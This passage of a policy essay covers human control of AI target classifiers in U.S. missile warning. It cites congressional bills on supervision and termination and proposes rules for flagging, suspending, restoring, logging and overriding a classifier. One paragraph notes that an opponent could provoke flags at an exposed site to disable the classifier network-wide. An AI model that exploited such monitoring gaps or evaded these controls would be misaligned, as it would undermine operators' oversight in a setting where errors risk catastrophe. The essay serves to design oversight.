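Congress has moved in the same direction. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires a senior steering committee on advanced AI and a standard way to assess the models that the department uses. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for 2027 goes further. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), it would require human supervision, a means to intervene or terminate, a fail-safe that allows manual control, adequate monitoring data for the people in charge, and records of how a system selected its targets. The bill would also create a repository for failures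 and near misses, and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

"Adequate monitoring data" could include a novelty score, although the wording does not require one. The bill would also give much of the work to the Pentagon's independent test office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House version is thinner and defers more to the Pentagon, but the House Armed Services Committee's text includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Liang considered the Senate text's final passage uncertain.

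### A rule for stopping false reports

The best existing model for suspending a classifier is USSTRATCOM's 2004 directive on theatre warning, which newer rules may have replaced. The directive distinguishes an operator's mistake from a system fault. If a fault has caused a false report, the site must stop the flow of false data, "if necessary" by disabling its own dissemination system. The directive does not require the site to get permission from a higher command first. The component command reports the fault to USSTRATCOM. The Missile Warning Center, which oversees the theatre network, tells affected users when an outage will reduce their warning.

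It makes sense to let the staff who first see a fault take the classifier off duty when missiles can arrive in minutes. A certifying official, like those who suspend people under the Personnel Reliability Program, might be asleep when a classifier begins to fail.

The rule would need two changes to suit a classifier. It applies once reports are already known to be false, so a site would need further grounds for acting on doubt, such as a failed replay test. It also stops all of the site's reports. If operators can still read the infrared data, the site should remove only the classifier's labels and keep reporting by hand, because in strategic warning a site that stopped reporting to avoid a false report could also suppress a true one.

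The table sets out one possible procedure. The first two columns are a proposal, and the third shows the existing practice or text behind it.

| Question | Proposed rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives a flag? | The operator, together with the sensor data. The Missile Warning Center also receives clusters of flags and signs of drift | The center already monitors the health of the theatre network |
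| Who may suspend the classifier? | The site commander, at one site. The center, at several | A theatre site may disable its own dissemination |
| What restores it? | The site commander's decision if nothing in the software has changed. Otherwise, a control board's approval | Boards already control changes to the warning system |
| What do staff log? | The input, score, threshold, model version, withheld answer, each person's decision and the true cause once known | The Senate bill's records and incident repository |
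| Who may override a suspension? | A named officer above the site, in writing and for a fixed period | Proposed notices to Congress about waivers |

*Flags and suspension.* Each flag withholds only one answer, so the site commander can usually wait until the event is over to decide whether to suspend the classifier. But if the classifier produces false reports without any flag, as a faulty chip produced false missile counts in 1980, the commander should suspend it at once and cancel the reports already sent. Theatre crews already have a drill for cancelling a false report. The site sends a cancellation message and repeats the word "cancel" three times on the voice network. The center asks the other sites what they have seen, then checks that each key user has heard the cancellation.

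A suspension at one site shouldn't automatically spread to others that run the same model. If it did, an opponent who provoked flags at the most exposed site could disable the classifier everywhere. The center can see whether the other sites have the same problem, so it is better placed to decide on a wider suspension.

*Restoration.* If glare caused the flags and the sun has moved, the site commander can put the classifier back into use once it passes a replay test. Hayes quotes Strategic Command's 2011 instruction on the "strict control" of warning systems and procedures through review and configuration boards. Any new or retrained model, and any new detector or threshold, should need those boards' approval, based on fresh tests. Whoever repaired the classifier should not be the only person to certify the repair.

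Staff should log the detector's flags, confirmed errors that raised no flag, and a random sample of ordinary answers. A log of flags alone would leave out the detector's misses. Staff also need to record overrides that turned out well, because a reviewer who sees only the failures cannot judge whether officers override too often.

*Overrides.* Commanders may have good reasons to keep a suspended classifier running, for example when a huge salvo leaves too few operators to read every plume. A legislative provision in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, offers a model for documenting these overrides. It would require the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09, with the reason, a description of the system and the expected duration. An officer in the middle of an attack has no time to write a report, but can state a reason aloud on a recorded line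 and set the override to expire after an hour.

An override lets staff use a doubtful classifier, but it provides no new evidence that the classifier's answers are right. The display should therefore still mark the input as unlike the tested data, and staff should not use the classifier's percentage to support a report of "high confidence" to the president.

The procedure also needs a deputy for every named officer. The warning mission has a similar backup under the 2011 instruction, which has Strategic Command assess a missile attack if the command that normally does so cannot. If neither the officer nor the deputy can be reached, the suspension should stand, and operators should report from the sensor data.
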